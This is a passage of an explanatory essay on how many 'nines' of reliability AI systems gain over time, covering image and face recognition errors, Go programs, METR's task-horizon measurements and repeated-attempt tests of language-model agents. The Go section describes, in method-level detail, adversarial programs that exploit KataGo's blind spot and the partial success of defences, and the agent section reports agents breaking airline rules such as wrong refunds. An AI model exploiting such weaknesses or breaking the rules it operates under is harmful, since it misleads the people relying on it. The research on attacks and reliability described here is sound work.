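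Recht and colleagues fitted a straight line to the programs' scores on the old and new CIFAR-10 pictures. If the line held throughout, a program with a perfect score on the old pictures, or an unlimited number of nines, would get 96.3% on the new ones, or 1.4 nines. The line surely bends before that point, but even the best program they tested had only 1.3 nines on the new pictures.

Face recognition has the same problem on a larger scale, because cameras and poses vary. In March 2023 the best programs failed to put the right person first in 0.08% of searches with mugshots, 0.54% with webcam pictures and 5.17% with faces in profile. They failed in 3.87% of searches with photos from immigration kiosks, where people look down at the screen, sometimes by more than 45 degrees, and the fixed camera can cut off a tall person's face above the eyes.

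Those figures are for the best program in each test, and a single program's results can vary even more. With a threshold that allowed false matches in 0.3% of searches, Neurotechnology's algorithm missed 0.26% of people in mugshots and 24.12% in kiosk photos, a difference of two nines. Matching visa photos to pictures from supervised border crossings was almost as easy as matching mugshots, and the best program missed 0.09%. A border agency that replaced its kiosks with supervised cameras might therefore gain about a nine and a half without changing the software.

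## Go programs: fast gains against people, lasting weakness to an adversary

Programs that play the board game Go gained a nine about every five months between 2015 and 2017, if failure means losing to an opponent of fixed strength. Face recognition took 3.7 years to gain one, even at its fastest. But in 2022 researchers trained a program that beats one of the strongest Go programs in 97% of games, though it loses to amateurs. Attempts to fix the weakness have only partly worked.

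### From 5–0 to 100–0

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI lab DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. It was the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a head start. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. Around New Year 2017, a version known as Master won 60 online games in a row against professionals. That October DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which beat the version that had played Lee 100–0.

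AlphaGo lost only the fourth game to Lee. It answered Lee's unexpected 78th move badly, and its estimate of its chances of winning did not drop until about eight moves later.

These matches are too short to demonstrate many nines. One loss in five games is consistent with a true loss rate anywhere from 0.5% to 72%. By the rule of three, even 100 straight wins show only that the loss rate is below 3%, or 1.5 nines. Evidence of higher reliability has to come from ratings.

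### Converting ratings into nines

The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each player a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts their results. A player with a lead of D points should score 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), counting a draw as half a win. The rest is the failure rate:

failure rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

A failure rate of 10% requires 10^(D/400) to equal 9, so the lead D must be 400 × log10(9), or about 380 points. A failure rate of 1% requires a lead of 400 × log10(99), or about 800 points, and 0.1% requires about 1,200. Each nine therefore adds roughly 400 points to the required lead.

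*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* gives ratings for four versions of AlphaGo. The table converts those ratings into nines against an opponent as strong as the version that beat Fan Hui.

| Version | Known for | Rating | Nines | Chips used in play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Fan | 5–0 against Fan Hui, October 2015 | 3,144 | 0.3 | 176 graphics chips |
| AlphaGo Lee | 4–1 against Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 3,739 | 1.5 | 48 of Google's AI chips |
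| AlphaGo Master | 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4,858 | 4.3 | 4 of Google's AI chips |
| AlphaGo Zero | 89–11 against Master, October 2017 | 5,185 | 5.1 | 4 of Google's AI chips |

That is a gain of 4.8 nines in two years. The last figure implies one loss in about 127,000 games. Nobody has played that many, so the figure depends on the formula holding far beyond the data. The formula does well where we can check it. It predicts a score of 87% from Zero's 327-point lead over Master, and Zero won 89 games out of 100.

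### What a nine costs in computing power

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how playing strength depends on computing power in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots of them at different stages, and had the snapshots play about 700 million games. Among the best networks for each amount of training computation, ten times as much computation added 500 Elo points. A nine takes 400 points, so it multiplies the computation by

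10^(400/500) ≈ 6.3

The amount required rises by a factor of a = 500/400 = 1.25, far more slowly than the 120,000-fold per nine estimated for ImageNet's first guess.

Jones describes a toy model that behaves similarly. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing power, and the highest number wins. A player with nine times as many draws wins 90% of the time, and one with 99 times as many wins 99% of the time. Each nine takes about ten times the computing power (a = 1), slightly more than Jones measured.

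Results are similar in other games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites work by Neumann and Gros that found the same kind of power law in Connect Four and Pentago. In Go, according to the website of KataGo, a strong open-source program, doubling the program's speed adds an estimated 150 to 250 rating points. At that rate, each additional nine takes three to six times as much computation during play.

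The curve ends at perfect play, which Jones's best networks reached on the 9×9 Hex board after about three hours of training on one graphics card. Each extra row and column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. Go's full-sized board is 19×19, so Go programs are probably still far from perfect play.

Better methods also added nines. When Silver and colleagues trained different network designs on the same set of games, a newer type of network added over 600 points. Using one network instead of two to choose moves and judge positions added about 600 more, so each change was worth about 1.5 nines. KataGo also gained from better methods. According to its training history, a run that began in December 2019 took 12 to 14 days to overtake an earlier 19-day run and finished more than 700 points ahead after about five months, or roughly one nine every two and a half months.

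### Why the effort was cheap

AlphaGo Zero learned entirely by playing itself. Before each move, it used its network to explore possible continuations, and this search usually found a better move than the network's first choice. DeepMind then trained the network to predict both the move chosen by the search and the eventual winner. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

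In three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, at about 0.4 seconds a move, without any human games to learn from. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, which DeepMind had trained for several months. The rules determine who won, so there are no labelling mistakes like those in ImageNet, and a lost game harms nobody. Because the program plays itself, its opponent improves at the same pace and keeps exposing new weaknesses. Developers of driverless cars have to wait much longer for the next rare failure.

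Winning is also an easier standard than playing without mistakes. A small advantage on each move adds up over 200 moves, so a program can win almost every game while often choosing an inferior move. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compared small self-taught programs with exact solvers that identify the best moves. In Connect Four, the standard program chose a best move 78.5% of the time, or 0.7 of a nine per move, and made at least one mistake in each of its 60 test games. In positions reached by random moves, it chose a best move only 59% of the time. Some of these mistakes may only have delayed a win, since the solver ranks faster wins above slower ones.

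People with a head start can still beat the strongest programs. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone advantage, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). The two stones gave Shin an 18.5-point lead on the board and an estimated 99% chance of winning. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, while Shin had five hours. The program can have a win rate with many nines in even games and still be only a couple of stones better than the best human.

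### The opponent that amateurs can beat

Lee Sedol retired in 2019, calling AI "an entity that cannot be defeated". In 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program purely to exploit KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*). This adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself, and could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first adversary got KataGo to end games too early. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo did no search, although its training took only 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. Once KataGo had a simple hand-written rule to defend against this, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

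Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the repaired KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined about 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human. KataGo repeatedly let the adversary capture a large ring-shaped group of stones. Its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

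The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs. Elo ratings can't describe this, because they assume that if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C. A Go expert on the research team learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

More search helped KataGo much less against the adversary than it does against ordinary opponents. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, about 2,400 times as many, it still lost 72% of 50 games. It gained about 40 Elo points per doubling of search, compared with the 150 to 250 listed on its website. If that pace continued, KataGo would need roughly another 10,000-fold increase in search to win 90% of games. Examining 10 million positions already takes over an hour per move on a good home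 computer, so each move would then take more than a year.

### Rare faults and reachable faults

Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before, although KataGo had been in public use for about three years. Self-play had missed them too, probably because both sides had the same blind spot. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, suspect that playing only against an equal that reasons the same way discourages exploration. A shared blind spot is a kind of common-cause failure, but here it also hides the fault from the training process.

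The failure rate on ordinary inputs weights each fault by how often it comes up. An adversary can choose the inputs, so even a rare fault can decide every game. A program with 1,000 faults, each of which loses one ordinary game in a billion, would have six nines against ordinary opponents. Fixing 999 of the faults would raise that to nine nines, but an adversary that can steer the game to the last fault would still win every time.

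The Go programs' weakness to an adversary differs from the drop in accuracy on new ImageNet pictures, which nobody had chosen to fool the programs. Few people on the road are trying to make a driverless car crash, so Waymo's record mostly measures ordinary failures. But an impostor at a border gate has a reason to look for a face recognition program's weak points.

### Retraining against the attack

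KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions typical of the attack. By May 2023 the original adversary lost all 50 games against a new KataGo network that used only light search. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same network when that network searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: KataGo's continued retraining, nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender, and a new program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. They trained new adversaries against each. The table also includes the earlier results and one figure from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI.

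| Program | Positions examined per move | Games lost to an adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, 2022, before retraining | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, before retraining | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
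| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

None of these programs reaches even one nine against the adversaries in the table. The rows don't show a steady trend, partly because the adversaries differ. The 91% result comes from a new exploit in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. Most of the other adversaries use variations on the original attack that a human would find no harder to defend against than the original.

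The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move. However, the adversary that won 42% did so when the defender examined 16 times as many positions, and training it took only 26% as much computation as training the defender.

Training a Go program to resist an attack takes relatively little computation once the developers have examples of it. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. As with the bugs in Nagel and Skrivan's programs, most of the effort goes into finding the next fault. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully, and suggest looking for ways to generate attacks with less computation. Wang and colleagues also think that much more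 of this training could make attacks take too much computation to find.

In August 2026 KataGo's training run switched to transformer networks, which its developers describe as stronger and more efficient. The new networks should gain more nines against ordinary opponents, but the vision transformer's 78% loss rate suggests that changing the type of network alone won't remove the weakness to an adversary.

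## Language-model agents measured by task length

An AI agent (a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task step by step) does jobs of many kinds and lengths. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates agents by the length of the jobs they can complete. Its data suggest that, at the latest pace of progress, each nine of reliability on tasks of a given length takes between 12 and 20 months. But METR measures success rates of 50% and 80%, which are 0.3 and 0.7 of a nine, so any estimate for higher success rates is an extrapolation.

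### Timing people, then testing agents

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples, takes about an hour. The longest task takes 30 hours. Skilled professionals spent a total of 2,529 hours attempting most of the tasks, and METR took the average time of those who succeeded as each task's length. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the length instead.

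Each agent then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve to its success rates:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h. A success rate of 80% requires (t/h)^β to equal 1/4, so

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

When β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

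The hours in a ten-hour horizon measure how hard the task is, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### From two seconds to a working week

OpenAI's GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of two seconds in 2019. By early 2025, the company's o3 model had reached 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the longest 50% horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days) over that period. The 80% horizon doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days, but was four to six times shorter.

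METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That was faster than some close observers expected. In January, Cotra had guessed that the year-end record would be around 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

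In March 2026, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but its 80% horizon was only a little over one hour.

The doubling time of task horizons is better established than any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in those times as large as the typical spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public, about 15% of the total, reduced that model's horizon from 12 hours to seven.

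The recent acceleration is less certain than the long-run trend because it depends on the longest tasks. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and most human times in the November test set are also estimates. If METR's estimates are too high for the longest tasks, it has overstated the newest models' horizons and understated the doubling time.

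All these figures describe well-specified tasks that a computer can mark. METR (2026) reports finding, with the same method, horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when agents had to operate software by looking at the screen. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, where feedback is poor or the agent has to look for information. Naam (2026) points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons from AI companies' internal work are also far shorter.

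An agent's measured horizon also depends on which humans are timed. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some of METR's own programming jobs, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times. An agent with a ten-hour horizon based on contractors' times may therefore have a horizon of two hours or less based on maintainers' times. If the failure rate is proportional to task length, using contractors' times instead of maintainers' adds about one nine to the same agent's measured reliability on a "one-hour task".

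### What happens at the horizon

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to figures posted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that the agent has an even chance on every task, or that it always completes half of them and never the rest. METR found that GPT-5 fell between these two cases. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

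If every task had been a coin toss, six runs would have agreed on only one task in 32. So most of GPT-5's failures at this length came from tasks it couldn't do at all. Those tasks caused two-thirds of its failures, if it succeeded in half its runs on the third of tasks with mixed results. Succeeding every time on that mixed third would have raised its success rate only to 67%, still less than half a nine. To reach 90%, GPT-5's successors had to learn to do most of the tasks it always failed, which is more like fixing a long tail of faults than making one machine run more steadily.

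### A constant chance of failure per minute

METR's curve describes how success falls with length but doesn't explain it. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation: an agent runs the same risk of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains. This makes the hazard rate constant, as it is for a radioactive atom, and the 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life. As Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, puts it in a formula,

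success rate = (1/2)^(t/h)

Doubling a task's length squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The horizon for any success rate p follows by taking logarithms:

horizon at p = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For 80% this gives 0.32h, about a third of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about a seventieth, and the 99.9% horizon about a seven-hundredth (Ord's paper misprints this last one as a seventieth). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model Ord considered, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord judged this close enough to the predicted third, given the noise in the data.

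The time per nine follows from the same formula. When a task is much shorter than the horizon, the failure rate is roughly

0.69 × t/h

so cutting it tenfold on tasks of a fixed length takes a horizon ten times as long. That is log2(10) = 3.3 doublings, or 23 months at the old pace of seven months per doubling and 12 months at the new one. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would fail 1.7% of one-hour tasks. A year later its successor would fail 0.17% of them.

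Ord thinks a constant hazard would make sense if a long task is a chain of subtasks and failing any one of them ruins the whole. A constant hazard would also suggest that agents are bad at recovering from their mistakes. But Kwa and colleagues found signs in failed runs that recovery was improving. Repeating the same unsuccessful action accounted for 12 of 31 failed runs by an early version of GPT-4, but only two of 32 by OpenAI's later o1.

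### Hamilton's correction

In January 2026 the researcher Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, it is

success rate = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

With k = 1 this is Ord's constant hazard. The hazard falls as the task goes on if k is less than 1 and rises if k is more than 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, which convinced Ord to give up the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Ord describes the estimates as clustered around 0.6, with little change as models improved.

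Each nine takes much longer when k is lower. The failure rate on short tasks becomes about 0.69 × (t/h)^k, so with k = 0.6, doubling the horizon divides the failure rate by 1.5 instead of 2. Each nine then takes 3.3/k = 5.5 doublings, or 39 months at the old pace and 20 at the new one. The 99% horizon shrinks to about 1/1,200 of the 50% horizon. But Hamilton's estimates of k for the best models go up to 0.9, and at that value each nine takes 13 months at the new pace.

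The next table compares the three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. For METR's curve, it uses β = 0.86, which makes the 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% horizon.

| | Constant hazard | METR's curve, β = 0.86 | Weibull curve, k = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% horizon | 13 hours | 8 hours | 6 hours |
| 90% horizon | 6.1 hours | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 99% horizon | 35 minutes | 12 minutes | 2 minutes |
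| 99.9% horizon | 3.5 minutes | 47 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Months per further nine, at 3.6 months per doubling | 12 | 14 | 20 |

The curves differ by only a factor of two at 80%, where there are data, but by a factor of 17 at 99% and about 80 at 99.9%. The data don't show which one to use. Hamilton found that METR's curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull curve, while Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before looking at the data. In Hamilton's fits the two 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20, and Ord concludes that horizons at this level are "deeply uncertain". The two curves also did about equally well when METR used them to predict results on tasks left out of the fit.

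There is also reason to distrust the Weibull curve for very short tasks, because a curve that fits the middle of the data can give absurd answers at the second nine. Hamilton's k for the human professionals was about 0.37, and in Ord's reading of METR's chart they had a 50% success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half. On a Weibull curve with those values, skilled people would be 99% reliable only on tasks lasting less than a tenth of a second. According to METR's note on limits, people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, which may be why their curve is so shallow.

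### Falling hazard, or a mix of tasks?

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard appear to fall even when it is constant within every task. Suppose half the tasks of each length carry a 0.1% risk of failure per minute of human work and the other half carry a 5% risk. The agent would then complete 79% of ten-minute tasks, 49% of one-hour tasks and 44% of two-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, a 49% success rate at one hour would imply 24% at two hours. The success rate levels off because the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks at one hour.

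Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that whenever β is 1 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce METR's curve exactly, and so can a mixture of tasks with rising hazards. A Weibull fit with k = 0.6 therefore shows only that k within a single task is at least 0.6, however much data goes into the fit.

Running an agent more than once on the same task can help show whether its hazard rate is constant. If it is, the agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as to succeed once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the hazard rate rises during a task, the second hour of a long task is riskier than a repeat of the first, so two successes at one hour are more likely than one success at two hours.

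GPT-5 always completes a third of the tasks near its horizon and sometimes completes another third. Two runs both succeed on the first group and on perhaps a quarter of the second, or about 42% of all these tasks. METR's horizons for GPT-5 imply that a single run has the same success rate on tasks of about three and a half hours. If the hazard were constant, that length would be double the horizon, or more than four and a half hours. The shorter length points to a rising hazard.

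Zhao made a more careful version of this comparison on METR's two public sets of results. None of the main analyses found clear evidence that the hazard falls. For the five most capable models in the older set, it appeared to rise. Results from the newer set were less clear. The same test, which compares only runs from separate batches, found a rising hazard for three of the five models with enough data. When Zhao used only tasks for which METR had timed people, a rise was no longer clear for any of ten models.

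The result also depends on several assumptions that can't be checked with METR's data, including that an agent's runs at the same task fail independently and that long tasks are the same mixture of easy and hard as short ones. Even if both hold, a rising hazard could mean that mistakes pile up as the agent works, or that long tasks are harder for agents than the human times suggest. To tell these apart, researchers would need to test agents on the same task cut off at different points. Zhao also suggests planting errors along the way to see whether the agent recovers.

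Zhao's middle estimate for the most capable models in the newer set corresponds to a k of about 2 within a task. If that is right, and each new model increases the length it can manage by the same factor on every task, then doubling the horizon divides the failure rate on a given task by four. A nine therefore takes 1.7 doublings, or six months at the new pace. A company automating one repetitive job could gain nines two or three times as fast as METR's curve implies. A company that gives its agents many kinds of work wouldn't see the same speedup, because the average over all tasks of that length includes those that agents still can't do, and so improves more slowly.

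### Why there is no 99% horizon

METR doesn't publish horizons above 80%. In its note on limits, it says that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, which agrees with the rule of three. In early 2026, METR had only about 230 tasks in total, from one second to more than 20 hours long. The tasks for a 99% horizon would also need to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time people on them.

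Mistakes in the tasks would also limit scores, as wrong labels do on ImageNet. If 2% of the tasks were broken or unfairly marked, every agent's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

However, some failures on easy tasks are real. METR noticed that agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, so it tried fitting a curve that never rises above 99.5%. It based that ceiling loosely on research that found people fail between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks. If agents have such a ceiling, they can't exceed 2.3 nines, no matter how short the task or how long their horizon. Engineers would have to find and fix the cause of these failures separately.

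METR expects the true 99% horizon to show a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have risen together. Their shared rise is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR warns that the 80% figure is not a fully independent estimate. The fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, h and β, so results at one end affect the other. An agent that gets better at very hard tasks can therefore end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

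One of METR's experiments shows how large this effect can be. METR counted every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. This could only improve the agent's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to account for a few odd failures on easy tasks. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, so the ratio between the two horizons fell from about 11 to about 4. On METR's curve, a nine of reliability then takes about three and a half doublings instead of almost six, or less than 13 months instead of 21.

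Until March 2026, an error in METR's fitting method also made every curve slightly too shallow and generally lowered the 80% horizons. The early finding that these were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons was therefore probably somewhat exaggerated. Differences between tasks of the same length may matter more. Zhao cites an analysis by Jonas Moss in which accounting for these differences changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

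### How steady is the time per nine?

Each nine takes a constant time only if the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate and the curve keeps its shape as it moves toward longer tasks. The doubling rate held fairly steady from 2019 to early 2025, but the doubling time has since fallen from seven months to 3.6. If the curve has kept its shape, nines now arrive about twice as fast as before, whereas people who talk about the march of nines usually fear a slowdown.

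The best evidence on the shape of the curve comes from METR's own comparison of statistical models. A version with the same β for every agent predicted the left-out tasks better than one with a separate β for each. Hamilton's k also stayed roughly constant as language models improved. Both results suggest that progress so far has shifted the whole curve without changing its steepness. But the shared β may have predicted better only because the individual estimates are so noisy, and neither result provides much evidence about what happens beyond the first nine.

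Equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Drew Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how a task's difficulty for an AI varies with the time it takes a person, without assuming the shape of that relationship. They found that difficulty hardly changes between two and 30 minutes and rises steadily elsewhere. Extending a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

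For a model with a 50% horizon of a working week, the constant hazard and METR's curve both put the 99% horizon at about the length of these tasks. The model's success rate should be nearly the same at two minutes as at 30, so a tiny improvement could move its 99% horizon from two minutes to 30. At the current doubling rate, that gain would take 14 months. Progress could then look slow again for a while, even if the 50% horizon kept doubling at the same rate.

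METR's curves also leave out effort. AI companies have been spending more each year, so a steady pace means that each nine costs more than the last. If the total effort put into AI agents doubles every year and a nine takes 12 months, the total doubles with each nine. If a nine takes 20 months, the total grows 3.2-fold with each one. Either increase would be far smaller than the hundredfold increases in use or data that a nine took in IBM's software and on ImageNet, but the pace would still depend on budgets that keep growing.

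## Language-model agents measured by repeated attempts

METR's horizons come from average success rates, which don't show whether an agent that completes a task today would complete it again tomorrow. Other researchers test this by running agents on each task several times and counting how often every attempt succeeds. Agents score much lower on this measure. On one test of easy questions, the best five models get 96% to 98% right on a single try but average 86% when they have to be right every time. Researchers disagree about whether closing such gaps takes separate work or will happen as models improve.

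### Passing every time

The usual measure is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If the agent succeeds at a task with probability p and the attempts are independent, that task contributes p^k to the average.

Two agents can both have one nine on single attempts and still score differently when a test requires repeated successes. Suppose one has a 90% chance of success on every task. It passes eight attempts in a row with probability 0.9^8, or 43%. The other always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest, so it scores 90% however many attempts the test requires.

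A company that gives its agent a different job every time would see the same number of failures from either agent. If the company repeats the same few jobs every day, the second agent is much better, because a few trial runs will show which jobs it can do. The first agent could fail at any of them, but a second attempt usually works, so someone who can easily check the results might prefer it.

Requiring k successes in a row multiplies a small failure rate by about k, which reduces reliability by about log10(k) nines, or 0.9 nines for eight attempts. An agent with the same success rate on every task needs to succeed on 98.7% of attempts (1.9 nines) to pass eight in a row 90% of the time (one nine).

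*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure along with a test of customer service agents. The test, usually written tau-bench, was first released in 2024. The agent works for an online shop or an airline. It has a database and a set of rules, and it talks to a customer played by another language model. In one task, a customer wants to change a basic economy ticket. The airline's rules forbid that but allow cancellation within 24 hours of booking, so the agent should offer to cancel the ticket and book a new one. The agent passes if the database ends up in the right state and the customer has received the necessary information.

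OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, handled about 61% of the shop's requests and 35% of the airline's on a single attempt. It handled about 25% of the shop's requests eight times in a row. If its chance of success had been 61% on every request, that figure would have been 2%. So GPT-4o was already dependable on a substantial minority of requests, and most of its failures came from the others.

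### Fifteen models over 24 months

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University looked at how reliability has changed over time. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 26 of tau-bench's airline tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires an assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps.

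Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions five ways, injected tool faults with 20% probability, and changed data formats, such as the date format in a database. The agent rated its confidence after finishing, and another language model checked the record for broken rules.

From these runs they calculated twelve scores in four groups:

- Consistency: whether the agent gets the same result each time, by similar steps and at a similar cost.
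- Robustness: whether it still succeeds after rewording, faults and changes of format.
- Predictability: whether its confidence matches its results.
- Safety: how often it breaks rules, and how much harm that does.

Their overall reliability score averages the first three. They report safety separately because an average could hide rare but very harmful failures.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, with moderate gains on tau-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had solved on another run. Many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions, although most coped well with tool faults.

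The exceptions were that newer models estimate their overall chances of success much better, and the newest break far fewer rules. When they do break one, the harm is usually low to moderate, and the most common violation is getting a charge or refund wrong. But a model can correctly estimate that it succeeds 80% of the time without being able to identify which 20% it got wrong. The ability to tell successes from failures has generally improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models are worse at it. An agent needs this ability to hand the right tasks to a person, as Waymo's cars do when they request help.

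These scores are not counts of nines, though. Outcome consistency, the part that concerns success and failure, is

(2p − 1)^2

for a task the agent completes with probability p, averaged over tasks. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. If its success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, and if the rate then rises to 90%, consistency climbs back to 0.64. The failure rate has fallen by a factor of nine, almost a full nine, and the score has not changed. Five runs are also very few. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because some of its runs agree by luck.

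Rabanser and colleagues found, surprisingly, that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a problem. Another possibility is that smaller models fail the same tasks every time.

The robustness scores also make the loss of a nine look small, for a different reason. Each score is the success rate under the changed conditions divided by the success rate under normal conditions, capped at 1. An agent whose success rate drops from 99% to 90% loses a nine but still scores 0.91.

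A reliability score can therefore stay flat while the failure rate falls. The study shows that agents remain inconsistent, but it doesn't show that they have stopped gaining nines. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two tests cover a narrow range of real work, and that they tried only one way of connecting the models to tools on each. They also turned down the models' randomness where they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. The 26 airline tasks are too few to demonstrate even one nine. By the rule of three, an agent that solved all of them could still fail about one such task in nine.

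### Easy questions

By contrast, in *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on questions chosen to be so easy that a good model should never miss them. The test has 544 questions, in 136 families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

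The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, or 1.4 to 1.7 nines. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and related variants, they scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, or 0.7 to 1.1 nines. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Astra scored 92.4%, so it made at least one error in about ten of the 136 families.

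All five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, which suggests they can answer these questions, but not consistently. That is an easy standard to meet, since a model that gets a question wrong 25% of the time will still get it right at least once in four tries 99.6% of the time. Among 12 of the models, the at-least-once scores ranged from 98.5% to 100%, while the every-time scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, so a test that allowed retries would have hidden most of the difference between them.

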